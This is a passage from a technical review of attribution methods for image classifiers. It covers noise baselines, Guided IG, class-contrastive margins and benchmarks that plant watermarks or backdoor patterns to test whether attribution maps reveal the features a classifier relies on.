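The evidence against curved paths is strong for the diffusion model. For the flow-matching model, the curved path won slightly more often than the straight one, but six of its 13 wins came from a single metric. Shuffling the recovered noise between photographs did not worsen the results overall, and it improved the deletion score in all 12 tests. These compute-heavy methods therefore seem to outperform a black baseline mostly because they start from noise, which doesn't require a generator.

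### Gaussian noise against the other methods

The wider benchmark covered 15 methods. Besides insertion and deletion, it included three correlations between attributions and the effect of removing features. Faithfulness correlation uses random groups of 7,526 features, while monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate use 48 groups sorted by attribution. Three metrics measured localisation. The pointing game records how often the top pixel lies on the object, top-k intersection gives the share of the top 1,000 pixels that lie on it, and relevance rank accuracy gives the same share when the number of top pixels equals the number of pixels in the object. The last metric, random logit, measures how similar the map is to the map for a randomly chosen other class. A high value suggests the map does not depend on the class it is meant to explain.

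The scores below are means over the combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Metric | Integrated gradients, black | Guided IG, black | Expected gradients, dataset images | One Gaussian baseline | 16 Gaussian baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.174 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
| Insertion | 0.277 | 0.261 | 0.372 | 0.347 | 0.458 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.024 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.207 |
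| Monotonicity correlation | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.295 | 0.245 | 0.358 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.158 | 0.307 | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.550 |
| Pointing game | 0.709 | 0.820 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.851 |
| Top-k intersection | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.721 | 0.765 | 0.801 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.607 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| Random logit (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.478 | 0.527 | 0.400 |

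Averaging straight paths over 16 Gaussian baselines ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, but it used about 16 times as many gradients as the single-path methods. Even a single Gaussian baseline, using about the same number of gradients as ordinary integrated gradients, beat the black baseline on all nine metrics.

Some of the noise baseline's advantage may come from the pixel-removal test. Kavak and Wachinger replaced removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour to avoid favouring the black baseline. For ImageNet, that colour is close to mid-grey, which is also the centre of the Gaussian noise. But the localisation and random logit tests involve no replaced pixels, and the noise baseline did better on those too.

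The benchmark provides weaker evidence about which distribution is best. Expected gradients used a nominal 100 samples, with one point per baseline, while the 16 Gaussian baselines used 1,600 steps, so the comparison varied both the amount of computation and the distribution. For a pixel that affects the output linearly, averaging over Gaussian baselines moves the blind spot to mid-grey because the noise is centred there, just as averaging over black and white does. Kavak and Wachinger's claim that the Gaussian average resolves baseline blindness therefore does not hold for such pixels.

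### Guided IG in the same benchmark

Guided IG beat ordinary integrated gradients on seven of the nine means when both methods used a black baseline. It improved the deletion score in all six combinations of dataset and classifier but worsened the insertion score in five. It had the highest relevance rank accuracy of all the methods that ran on both classifiers. That lead came from the cat and dog photographs, since averaging over 16 Gaussian baselines scored higher on ImageNet.

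Comparing a change of baseline with a change of path requires results for four combinations of the two, and the results here cover three. The DiffID values come from the mean scores above.

| Path | Black baseline | One Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | DiffID 0.013, pointing game 0.709 | DiffID 0.221, pointing game 0.806 |
| Guided IG | DiffID 0.035, pointing game 0.820 | Not tested |

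Changing the baseline raised DiffID about ten times as much as guiding the path did, but guiding the path helped slightly more in the pointing game. Kavak and Wachinger never ran Guided IG with a noise baseline, so their data cannot show whether the two gains add up or overlap.

The irregular paths move features at random and ignore the classifier's gradients, so they do not fill the gap. Even so, they made a difference when the total was limited to about 100 steps. Nine irregular paths of 11 steps each, all from one noise image, scored better than a single straight path of 100 steps on insertion (0.398 vs. 0.347) and deletion (0.114 vs. 0.127, where lower is better), but worse on the other seven metrics. The finding that baselines matter more than paths is therefore based only on one kind of unguided path and on curved paths from generators.

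The benchmark also used different settings for Guided IG from those of 2021. Kavak and Wachinger used 100 steps and moved 25% of the features at a time. Instead of using anchors, they restricted the path tightly, with a limit of 0.02 on how far it could stray from the straight line, where 0 would give integrated gradients.

Results conflict on whether Guided IG outperforms expected gradients. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, Guided IG did better on insertion and deletion for every network, but in this benchmark expected gradients had better mean scores on both. One study replaced removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image, and the other used the mean colour. They also differed in whether they ranked pixels by absolute or signed attribution, which affects the ranking of pixels that count against the class.

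Kapishnikov and colleagues ran the closest existing test of Guided IG from noise baselines, using two random baselines. Guided IG with 20 anchors kept small leads on everyday photographs and almost none on retina images. They measured only annotation AUC, and two baselines leave a lot of sampling error. A direct test would run Guided IG and integrated gradients from the same 16 noise images, with the same number of steps, and compare the two methods on each photograph.

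## Comparing attribution scores for each class with the true label

An attribution map explains the score of only one class, whatever baseline and path the user chooses. A region that raises the score for "cow" may raise the score for "camel" even more. The user therefore needs a map for each plausible class to find out which score the region raises most. Comparing that class with the true label then shows whether the region pushed the classifier towards the correct answer or a wrong one.

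### Region scores and margins

The procedure below combines definitions from earlier sections. No published method appears to use exactly these steps.

1. Fix the image, the baseline, the path and the kind of score, such as logits. List the candidate classes, including the true class, the predicted class and any others with a noticeable probability.
2. Compute a signed attribution map for each candidate, with the same baseline and path for all of them.
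3. Divide the picture into regions, such as object and background, or the head, body and legs of an animal.
4. For each region R and class c, add up the attributions of all the features in the region. This sum is the region score S_c(R).
5. Find the class with the highest score in each region.
6. Compare that class with the true class t by computing the margin:

margin(R) = S_t(R) − max S_c(R) over all classes c other than t

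The margin is positive when the region supports the true class more than any other candidate, and negative when it supports another class more. Leaving a class off the list can make the margin too high but never too low, because the missing class might have been the strongest alternative to the true class.

If the regions cover the picture without overlapping, their scores for a class add up to the change in that class's logit from the baseline to the picture. Attributions often change sign across an edge, so a small shift in a region's outline can change the region's score. Repeating step 4 with slightly larger and smaller regions shows how much the scores depend on the exact outlines.

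The closest published work is *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026). It uses HiResCAM, which multiplies the values in the last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds up the products over channels. In a network that ends with a linear layer without a bias term, the resulting grid sums to the class's logit. Setpal and Liu split each logit into an object part and a context part, and subtract every rival class's map from the true class's map. They use the result to train better classifiers, whereas the margin here is for diagnosing an existing one. Their grid is also coarse, with 7 by 7 cells in the standard version, and a cell over the background can respond to parts of the object.

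Other work covers parts of the comparison. *Shared Interest* (2021) measures how much the highlighted pixels overlap with a human-marked object, but not which class those pixels support. In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2022) groups a text classifier's errors by true and predicted class and averages the attributions in each group. In one neutral film review classified as positive, which ends "which is probably for the best", the word "best" received by far the highest attribution. The same grouping would work for region scores from many photographs of cows misclassified as camels.

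### A cow on sand and a cow on grass

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cow and camel, and both logits are 0 for the baseline. The input is a photograph of a cow on sand.

| Region | Score for cow | Score for camel | Margin for cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sand | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| Whole picture | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

The classifier predicts "camel" with probability 0.73. The attribution scores for the animal's pixels support the true label, so the evidence against it comes from the sand.

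Now suppose that the same cow stands on grass, and that the animal's scores stay the same.

| Region | Score for cow | Score for camel | Margin for cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Whole picture | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The classifier predicts "cow" with a probability of 0.99. The background now supports the true label and contributes more to the margin than the animal does. It is still a spurious feature, and the classifier relies on it as heavily as before.

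A classifier learns a spurious feature because the feature predicts the label in the training data, so the feature's margin will usually be positive on similar pictures. Agreement with the label on those pictures therefore does not show that a feature is valid.

In Setpal and Liu's example from the Waterbirds dataset, every training photograph shows a water bird in front of water or a land bird in front of land. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.7% of test pictures with the usual backgrounds, but only 41.7% with the backgrounds swapped. Someone who checked only pictures with the usual backgrounds would have found few errors to investigate.

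The size of the background's contribution is also a poor guide to how many predictions it would overturn. Setpal and Liu penalized context contributions while training networks and measured the context's share of total absolute attribution.

| Test | Context share, ordinary training | Context share, with penalty | Accuracy on changed backgrounds, ordinary training | Accuracy on changed backgrounds, with penalty |
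|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46% | 13% | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 32% | 15% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

The penalty cut the context's share by more than half in both tests, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly, to 94.4% for Waterbirds and from 82.9% to 81.9% for ImageNet.

In the cow example, the margins of the two regions add up to the margin of the whole picture. With three or more classes, they may not, because each region can have a different strongest rival. Suppose the classifier also has a horse class, and the animal on sand scores 2.0 for horse while the sand scores 0. The animal's margin falls to 1.0, since horse is now its strongest rival, and the sand's margin stays at −3.0. They sum to −2.0, although the margin for the whole picture is still −1.0. A user who wants margins that add up can compare every region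 with the same rival.

The class the model favours also depends on its logits at the baseline. If the camel logit is already 2 higher than the cow logit there, two regions that together favour cow by 1 still leave camel ahead by 1. Users should therefore report the baseline logits next to the region scores.

### Reasons for agreement and disagreement

A margin has several possible explanations, and a further image can often separate them.

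| Region and margin | Possible explanation | Further image | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, positive | Spurious feature that accompanies the label | The same grass without a cow | The cow logit stays high |
| Object, positive | Valid feature, such as the animal's shape | Other cows in new places and poses | The margin stays positive |
| Object, positive | Spurious feature on the object, such as an ear tag | The same cow without the tag | The margin falls sharply |
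| Background, negative | Spurious feature of another class | Sand without an animal | The camel logit stays high |
| Object, negative | Wrong label | A clearer picture of the same animal, for an expert to label | The expert names the class that the region favours |
| Object, negative | Feature shared between classes, such as a brown coat | A cow with a black and white coat | The margin becomes positive |
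| Either, near zero | Equal support for two classes | The same picture with the region replaced | Both logits change by similar amounts |
| Either, near zero | Baseline blindness | The same picture, with a different baseline | The margin moves away from zero |

Real photographs are better than edited ones for these checks, because a clumsy edit can create an image that the classifier handles unpredictably.

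Wrong labels appear even in research on this subject. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), illustrate their method with an image of a seabird labelled "black-footed albatross". The classifier gave that label a probability of 0.22 and "northern fulmar" 0.73. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, point out that the label is wrong. Anyone who trusted the label would have treated the evidence against "albatross" as a fault in the classifier.

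Similar classes often share features. If a dog's head scores 4.0 for beagle and 4.2 for English foxhound, its margin for beagle is −0.2, even though the head is legitimate evidence for both. The scores for each class should therefore accompany the margin.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied how a ResNet-50 distinguishes beagles from foxhounds. They used an algorithm to extract ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from the network's responses to beagle pictures, and applied integrated gradients to the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit. One concept favoured the foxhound, even though it came from beagle pictures. Another was important for the beagle logit but much less so for the difference. When they replaced the foxhound with a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured the beagle.

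Visser and colleagues also found that removing the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes changed the logit difference more than removing two random concepts. Their ranking's advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. They warn that reconstructing the network's responses from ten concepts loses information, so the sign and order of the scores are more reliable than their exact sizes.

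### Logits, probabilities and logit differences

Logits can rise by the same amount for all classes without affecting the prediction. If the sand's scores for cow and camel both rose by 4, to 3.5 and 6.5, the cow map would show the sand as stronger evidence for "cow" than the animal itself, yet both probabilities would be unchanged. The sand's margin would still be −3.0, because the increase cancels.

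Setpal and Liu prove for HiResCAM that adding any one map to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single class's map can therefore highlight a region that does nothing to separate the classes. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes whatever they share.

Probabilities avoid the problem in a different way. With y_k as the logit of class k and p_k as its probability, the slope of a probability is

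∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂y_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k × ∂y_k/∂x_i)

The slope of a class's probability is proportional to the slope of its logit minus a weighted average of the slopes of all the logits, so a feature that raises every logit equally has a slope of zero for every probability. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) note that two networks can give identical probabilities near a picture but have very different logit slopes. For this reason they recommend using probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients. Logit differences also avoid this problem, because networks with identical probabilities have identical logit differences.

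The class probabilities sum to 1 for every image, so their gradients with respect to any pixel sum to zero across the classes. If every class uses the same path, the probability attributions at each pixel also sum to zero. With two classes, the camel map is then the exact negative of the cow map, so computing both adds no information.

The table compares the three outputs for the two cow photographs, under the assumption that each region's effect on the logits builds up steadily along the path.

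| Output | Animal on sand | Sand | Animal on grass | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow logit | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Cow probability | 0.46 | −0.69 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cow logit minus camel logit | 2.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The animal affects the logits equally in both photographs, but its probability score falls from 0.46 to 0.20 when the background changes. On grass, the probability can only rise from 0.5 to 0.99, and that rise is split between the animal and the grass. This makes probability scores hard to compare between photographs.

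Attributing a logit difference explains why one class scores higher than another. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, and it doesn't flatten out when one of them approaches 1. But it ignores all other classes, so it can be large even when both classes are very unlikely.

Researchers disagree about which output to use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attributions computed from logits locate the relevant pixels better, and it uses logits for gradient and path methods, contrary to the advice of Lerma and Lucas. It also reports that the gap between the two outputs shrinks as the number of classes grows. The logit difference is clearly better for comparing a region with the true label because it measures that comparison directly.

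### Contrasts with many classes

An ImageNet classifier has 999 classes besides the true one, and there are several ways to combine them. In the first section's example, the logits were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car.

| Contrast for cat | Calculation | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival | 2 − 1 | 1 | Ignores every other class |
| Average rival | 2 − (1 + 0)/2 | 1.5 | Many irrelevant classes can hide a close rival |
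| Log-sum-exp | 2 − log(exp(1) + exp(0)) | 0.69 | Does not show which rival a region supports |

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) recommends averaging the rival logits when they are similar and taking their log-sum-exp when one dominates. The log-sum-exp contrast equals the logarithm of the odds of "cat", which are 0.665 to 0.335.

Wang and Wang compared the strongest-rival and average-rival contrasts on a classifier with 200 bird species. Subtracting the average of the 199 rivals' maps barely changed the maps. Subtracting the strongest rival's map made the maps for the two most likely species exact negatives of each other, and these maps contained nothing about the third. They proposed a weighted contrast, which subtracts each rival's map in proportion to that rival's share of the remaining probability.

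They also proved that, for plain gradients, this weighted contrast is the same as explaining the probability, apart from a scale factor. If α_s is the weight of rival s, then

∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t(1 − p_t) × (∂y_t/∂x_i − Σ α_s × ∂y_s/∂x_i)

with the sum over all classes except t. Wang and Wang extend the claim to integrated gradients, but both the scale factor and the weights generally change between the baseline and the picture. Integrated gradients for a probability therefore need not match a weighted contrast that uses only the final weights. Attributing the log-sum-exp contrast along the path applies the right weights at every point and leaves out the scale factor, which shrinks towards zero for confident predictions.

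Vu and colleagues' Contrastive Integrated Gradients compares the picture with the baseline rather than one class with another. It attributes the squared distance between their logits, summed over all classes. For the cow on sand, the squared distance is 2.5² + 3.5² = 18.5. If the effects build up steadily, the animal receives 11 and the sand 7.5. Both scores are positive, so the map would not show that the two regions favour different classes.

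### Class comparisons with Guided IG

Guided IG uses a separate path for each class, so the maps for two classes cannot simply be subtracted. Suppose the animal x1 and the background x2 both go from 0 to 1, the cow logit is the earlier function x1(1 + x2), and the camel logit is 3·x2. The table lists the attributions for the animal first, then the background.

| Path | Cow | Camel | Cow minus camel |
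|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Guided IG path for each class | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Guided IG path for the logit difference, used for both classes | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, −2) |
| Straight line | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 3) | (1.5, −2.5) |

When the path is computed for the cow logit alone, the background receives no credit. For the logit difference, the slope starts at −3 for the background (x2) and at 1 for the animal (x1). x1 moves first because its slope is smaller in magnitude. The background then receives credit for its joint effect with the animal, which changes its contribution to the difference from −3 to −2.

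Two methods give a sound comparison. The first runs Guided IG once, with the logit difference as the score. The second saves the images along one path and integrates each class's gradient over them. The resulting maps satisfy completeness for each class and can be subtracted from one another. With 200 steps and five candidate classes, the second method takes 1,000 gradients. A path guided by one score may still add noise to the other scores' attributions, so it helps to check whether the margins keep their signs on the straight-line path too.

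### Tests of class-contrastive maps

Wang and Wang tested their weighted contrast on five sets of similar-looking classes, including birds, aircraft and cars. They used two methods that work on a late layer of the network, including Grad-CAM, and selected only photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept either the pixels that supported the class or those that opposed it, and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's share of the two classes' combined probability.

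Eriksson and colleagues repeated this test on the bird dataset. They also made sure to alter the same number of pixels for the ordinary and contrastive maps. Before blurring, the average share in both studies was 0.71 for the top class and 0.29 for the second class. The table gives the Grad-CAM results.

| Class and pixels kept | Ordinary map, 2022 | Contrastive map, 2022 | Ordinary map, 2025 | Contrastive map, 2025 |
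|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, supporting | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, opposing | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, supporting | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, opposing | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The reproduction closely matched the original. In both studies, keeping only the pixels that the ordinary map marked as opposing the second class raised that class's share from 0.29 to about 0.4. Using the contrastive map to choose the pixels lowered the share, as it should.

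Eriksson and colleagues found an incorrect equation in the 2022 paper, and an image-alteration limit stated as 0.001 when the actual value was 0.003. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, and their own had much larger negative areas. They also noted that the results were expected, because the tests measure changes in probability, which is what the contrastive maps explain.

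Contrasting the classes made little difference when one class dominated. On bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the supporting pixels gave the top class a score of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that contrastive maps could still help with confident mistakes by comparing the wrong prediction with the correct class.

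Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether attribution maps for different classes differ. For each photograph, they measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most likely classes. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with one of four networks, but failed with that network when they used a different layer. Their own method, CASE, passed with all four. It removes the part of the target class's gradient that is shared with the three classes most often confused with the target.

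A map can pass this test without being faithful. Two random maps would pass easily because they would overlap in only about 5% of their top pixels, while correct maps for two breeds of dog may fail because both highlight the head. Williamson and colleagues therefore also measured how much the classifier's confidence fell when they removed the top pixels. CASE did about as well as the other methods on two networks, better than two of those methods on ConvNeXt, and worse than two of them on VGG.

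These tests cover methods that work on a network's internal layers. There is less evidence for path methods, but in Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, guiding the path did not make the maps more specific to a class.

Users may also trust contrastive maps more than the evidence justifies. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that users' confidence rose significantly when they saw contrastive explanations instead of standard ones. But Williamson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which visual explanations increased people's trust even when the model was wrong.

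### Greedy PIG and the whole class distribution

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, explain the probabilities of all classes at once. They look for a small set of pixels S that makes the classifier reproduce its original prediction, by maximizing

G(S) = Σ_c p_c(x) × log p_c(x_S)

Here x is the full photograph and x_S is a copy that shows only the pixels in S, with the others at their baseline values. The score is highest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

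Greedy PIG runs integrated gradients in rounds. After each round, it fixes the pixels with the highest attributions at their final values, then recomputes the attributions of the rest. This avoids selecting many pixels that carry the same information, because once one of them is fixed, the others add little.

Axiotis and colleagues compared the methods on 1,466 ImageNet photographs with the MobileNetV2 network and a grey baseline. Integrated gradients and Guided IG used 2,000 steps, and Greedy PIG used 100 rounds of 20 steps. The table gives the areas under two curves plotted against the number of visible pixels. One curve shows the probability of the top class, and the other shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities are from the original ones.

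| Method | Top-class probability (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 2.081 |
| Guided IG | 0.262 | 2.064 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.443 | 1.137 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.666 |

Greedy PIG leads by a large margin, but it selects pixels to do well on the same quantities that the test measures. Axiotis and colleagues note that when a classifier is uncertain, pixels selected for the top class can produce a more confident prediction than the whole photograph does. Such pixels may be weak evidence of how the classifier reached its original answer.

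In another test, Axiotis and colleagues checked whether the maps for different classes highlighted different parts of an image. They combined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and computed a map for each class. They counted a map as successful if most of its top 15,000 attributions fell on the photograph of its class. Across 25 grids, integrated gradients succeeded in 66% of cases and Greedy PIG in 83%. Axiotis and colleagues did not report a result for Guided IG.

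Explaining the whole distribution does not show which class a region supports. For the cow on sand, the classifier gives cow 0.27 and camel 0.73. If effects build up steadily, ordinary integrated gradients for the score G gives the sand 0.33 and the animal −0.22. The sand gets a positive score because it moves the prediction towards the classifier's final answer, even though that answer is wrong.

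## Testing whether attributions reveal features a model should not use

Nobody can look up which features a trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution map that highlights the sand behind a cow is right. To test such maps, researchers plant a feature themselves.

1. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to the training images so that it predicts the label.
2. Train a classifier, then remove the cue or move it to images of another class. If the classifier relies on the cue, its predictions should change.
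3. Compute attribution maps and check whether they highlight the cue.
4. Compute maps of the same images for a second classifier that does not rely on the cue. If these maps highlight the cue just as strongly, the highlighting is not evidence of reliance.

AttributionLab could skip step 2 because its creators set the network's weights by hand.

### A label hidden in the corner

Suppose a researcher takes 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and paints a white 2-by-2-pixel patch near the top left corner of each. The patch has ten possible positions, one for each digit, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy using only the patch. To confirm that the classifier does this, the researcher moves the patch on a picture of a 3 to the position for 7, and the prediction changes to 7.

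The correct attribution map for this classifier shows only four bright pixels in the corner, so it looks wrong. An edge detector's output outlines the digit and looks sensible, even though it is computed without the classifier.

Annotation AUC has the same flaw and can score the edge detector above the correct map. If the digit covers 100 pixels and annotators mark all of them, the correct map scores 0.497, slightly worse than a random ranking. If the edge detector responds equally to 80 of the digit's pixels and to 80 pixels outside it, including the patch, it scores 0.84.

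### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which they had placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they gave it skies and bamboo forests without animals, it predicted the matching label 97% of the time.

They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the attribution on the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, the best of the 15, and expected gradients scored 0.63.

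These scores come only from the network that had learned the backgrounds. Bamboo has many edges, so maps from a network that ignored the bamboo might also have resembled the ideal map to some extent.

Another experiment in the same work gives a reason to worry about this, because it suggests that a map can show a garment's shape even when the network has never learned about garments. Adebayo and colleagues computed integrated gradients maps of clothing pictures for a network trained on clothing and for networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The maps from the other networks looked fairly similar to those from the clothing network, with similarity scores of 0.67 to 0.70, but the pixel rankings had almost no correlation (between −0.003 and 0.002).

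They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and the attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

| Maps shown | Median rating, normal classifier | Median rating, classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
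| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for both classifiers. For every method, most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some of them still recommended the classifier. Participants much more firmly rejected classifiers with other faults, such as wrong training labels, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can judge a prediction about a dog, so participants might use the maps more in a field they know less about.

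### Known and unknown cues

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on the background knows where to look on the attribution map, but in practice the cue is often unknown. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests this difference with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always accompanied a single class.

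To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called this share the spurious score. A classifier counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table shows the structural similarity scores for integrated gradients and the hospital tag. The ideal map puts all the attribution on the tag.

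| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant classifier on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, the maps matched the ideal almost equally well whether or not the classifier used the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have wrongly concluded that the normal classifier used it. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, at 0.21.

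The last row represents a user who has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag to such a user. The low similarity scores show that the two classifiers' maps differed, but a difference between maps of untagged images does not point to a tag. All the methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

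In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog classifiers using one of three kinds of explanation or none. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. None of the explanations led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the classifier that relied on spurious cues. Among informed participants, only those using TCAV did so. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "stripes". The study used SmoothGrad as its attribution method, so it did not test how people use integrated gradients.

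### Telling unusual classifiers from normal ones

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether an abnormal classifier's maps differ at all from those of normal ones, rather than whether a map highlights the cue. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones.

For each photograph, they scored the abnormal network by dividing the average perceptual distance between its map and the 12 normal maps by the average distance among the normal maps. A method detected a fault if the abnormal network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network. A second test, called localisation, checked whether the score was higher on 40 images that triggered the fault than on 40 that did not. On this test, a result of 1 is perfect, and results between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable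 from chance.

| Fault | Networks detected by integrated gradients | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Class number printed in the corner of training images | 4 of 4 | 0.42 to 0.85 |
| Backdoor, a planted pattern that forces a chosen prediction | 1 of 6 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| One class missing from the training data | 0 of 3 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 0 of 1 | 0.85 |

Integrated gradients was the only one of the five methods to detect all four networks trained with printed class numbers. Grad-CAM detected one. Backdoors barely changed the maps of ordinary photographs, but the maps changed clearly when the image contained the backdoor's pattern. To detect a backdoor, as with the hospital tag, the user needs an image that contains the cue.

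The localisation score of 0.42 comes from the network trained with a class number on every image. That network was also much less accurate than normal on ordinary photographs, so its maps of those photographs may have been just as unusual as its maps of numbered ones.

Denain and Steinhardt describe their tests as easy, because real networks differ in far more than the random seed. They therefore treat failing the tests as strong evidence against a method, but passing them as only weak evidence for it. A user with one classifier and no healthy copies could not run the comparison.

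### Backdoors as planted features

Backdoors also allow a removal test that avoids half-erased pictures, the main weakness of insertion and deletion scores. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, retrained networks so that a faint watermark, or a pattern invisible to people, switched the prediction to a class the attacker chose. They computed attributions for that class on a picture with the pattern, then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture. If the highest-ranked pixels cover the pattern, replacing them should restore the original prediction. They also measured trigger recall, the share of the pattern's pixels that are among the highest-ranked ones.

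The benchmark covered ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. It included integrated gradients and three variants with other baselines or paths. These four methods were the most stable across datasets and did best on traffic signs. Methods based on plain gradients did best on CIFAR-10. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and a similar method. Every method was better at lowering the attacker's class than at restoring the true one. Making the watermark more visible did not help the methods find it.

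These results show that path methods can locate a pattern that controls the prediction. They do not measure false alarms, because Yang and colleagues scored only maps of the backdoored networks. A method that highlighted every watermark, whether or not the network used it, could therefore score well.

### A watermark that the classifier does not need

The most informative test so far compares classifiers trained on data that differ in how a watermark relates to the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. One group of classifiers was trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. A second group was trained with it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the label. A third group was trained without it. Each group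 had 25 classifiers, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random starting points.

The next table confirms this reliance. Each number in it is the probability that the classifier ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
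|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first group lost much accuracy when the link between watermark and label disappeared.

For each test picture, with and without the watermark, Clark and colleagues then divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three groups.

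For integrated gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark predicted the label in a classifier's training data explained only 2%. The classifiers that had never seen a watermark during training had the highest ratios. A simple edge detector also responded strongly to the watermark.

The 2% is statistically significant, so the maps do contain a trace of what the classifier learned. This helps reconcile the result with that of Denain and Steinhardt, who had 12 healthy networks for comparison and could detect every network trained on printed class numbers. But someone looking at a single map would see a bright watermark in either case.

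### Brightness, baselines and cancelled watermarks

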